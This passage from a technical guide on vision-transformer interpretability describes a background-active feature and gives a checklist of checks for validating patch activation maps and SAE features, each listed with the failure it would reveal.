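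The method also found a feature whose activation map is easy to misread. The feature is more active on the background than on the object, but it helps signal that an object is present. It ranked first among the patch features contributing to each of the three [CLS] features that the study breaks down in detail.

### A checklist for a finished map

The first six checks apply to almost any patch map. Few maps need all the others, and which ones a map needs depends on the readout and the claim in the caption.

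| Check | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Convert the brightest token's position to pixels by hand, counting [CLS] and registers | The whole map is shifted because the code dropped the wrong number of tokens |
| Redraw the map with a colour range fixed across images | A very weak activation looks strong |
| Redraw it as plain squares | The sharp outline comes from the upsampler |
| Look up the norm and the received attention of the brightest patches | The bright spots are artifact tokens |
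| Average the map over many unrelated images | The pattern belongs to the position and not to the content |
| Shift the crop by a few pixels and repeat | The pattern depends on where the patch borders fall |
| For a [CLS] attention map, measure the register share and compare the patch part with the full output | The map leaves out most of what the output used |
| For an SAE feature, measure the reconstruction error at the brightest patches | The dictionary describes those tokens badly |
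| Look at images where the feature is weak or inactive | The feature's name is wrong or too narrow |
| Attribute the highest activation to the input patches | The feature is active away from its cause |
| Repeat the attribution with a different baseline | The scores reflect the baseline more than the image |
| Run insertion and deletion tests against random and centre-first rankings | The attribution is no better than a guess |
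| Replace the marked region with realistic content, then do the same to another region of equal size | The marked region did not cause the activation |
| After an intervention, feed the reconstructed image back into the model | The picture changed but the feature did not |
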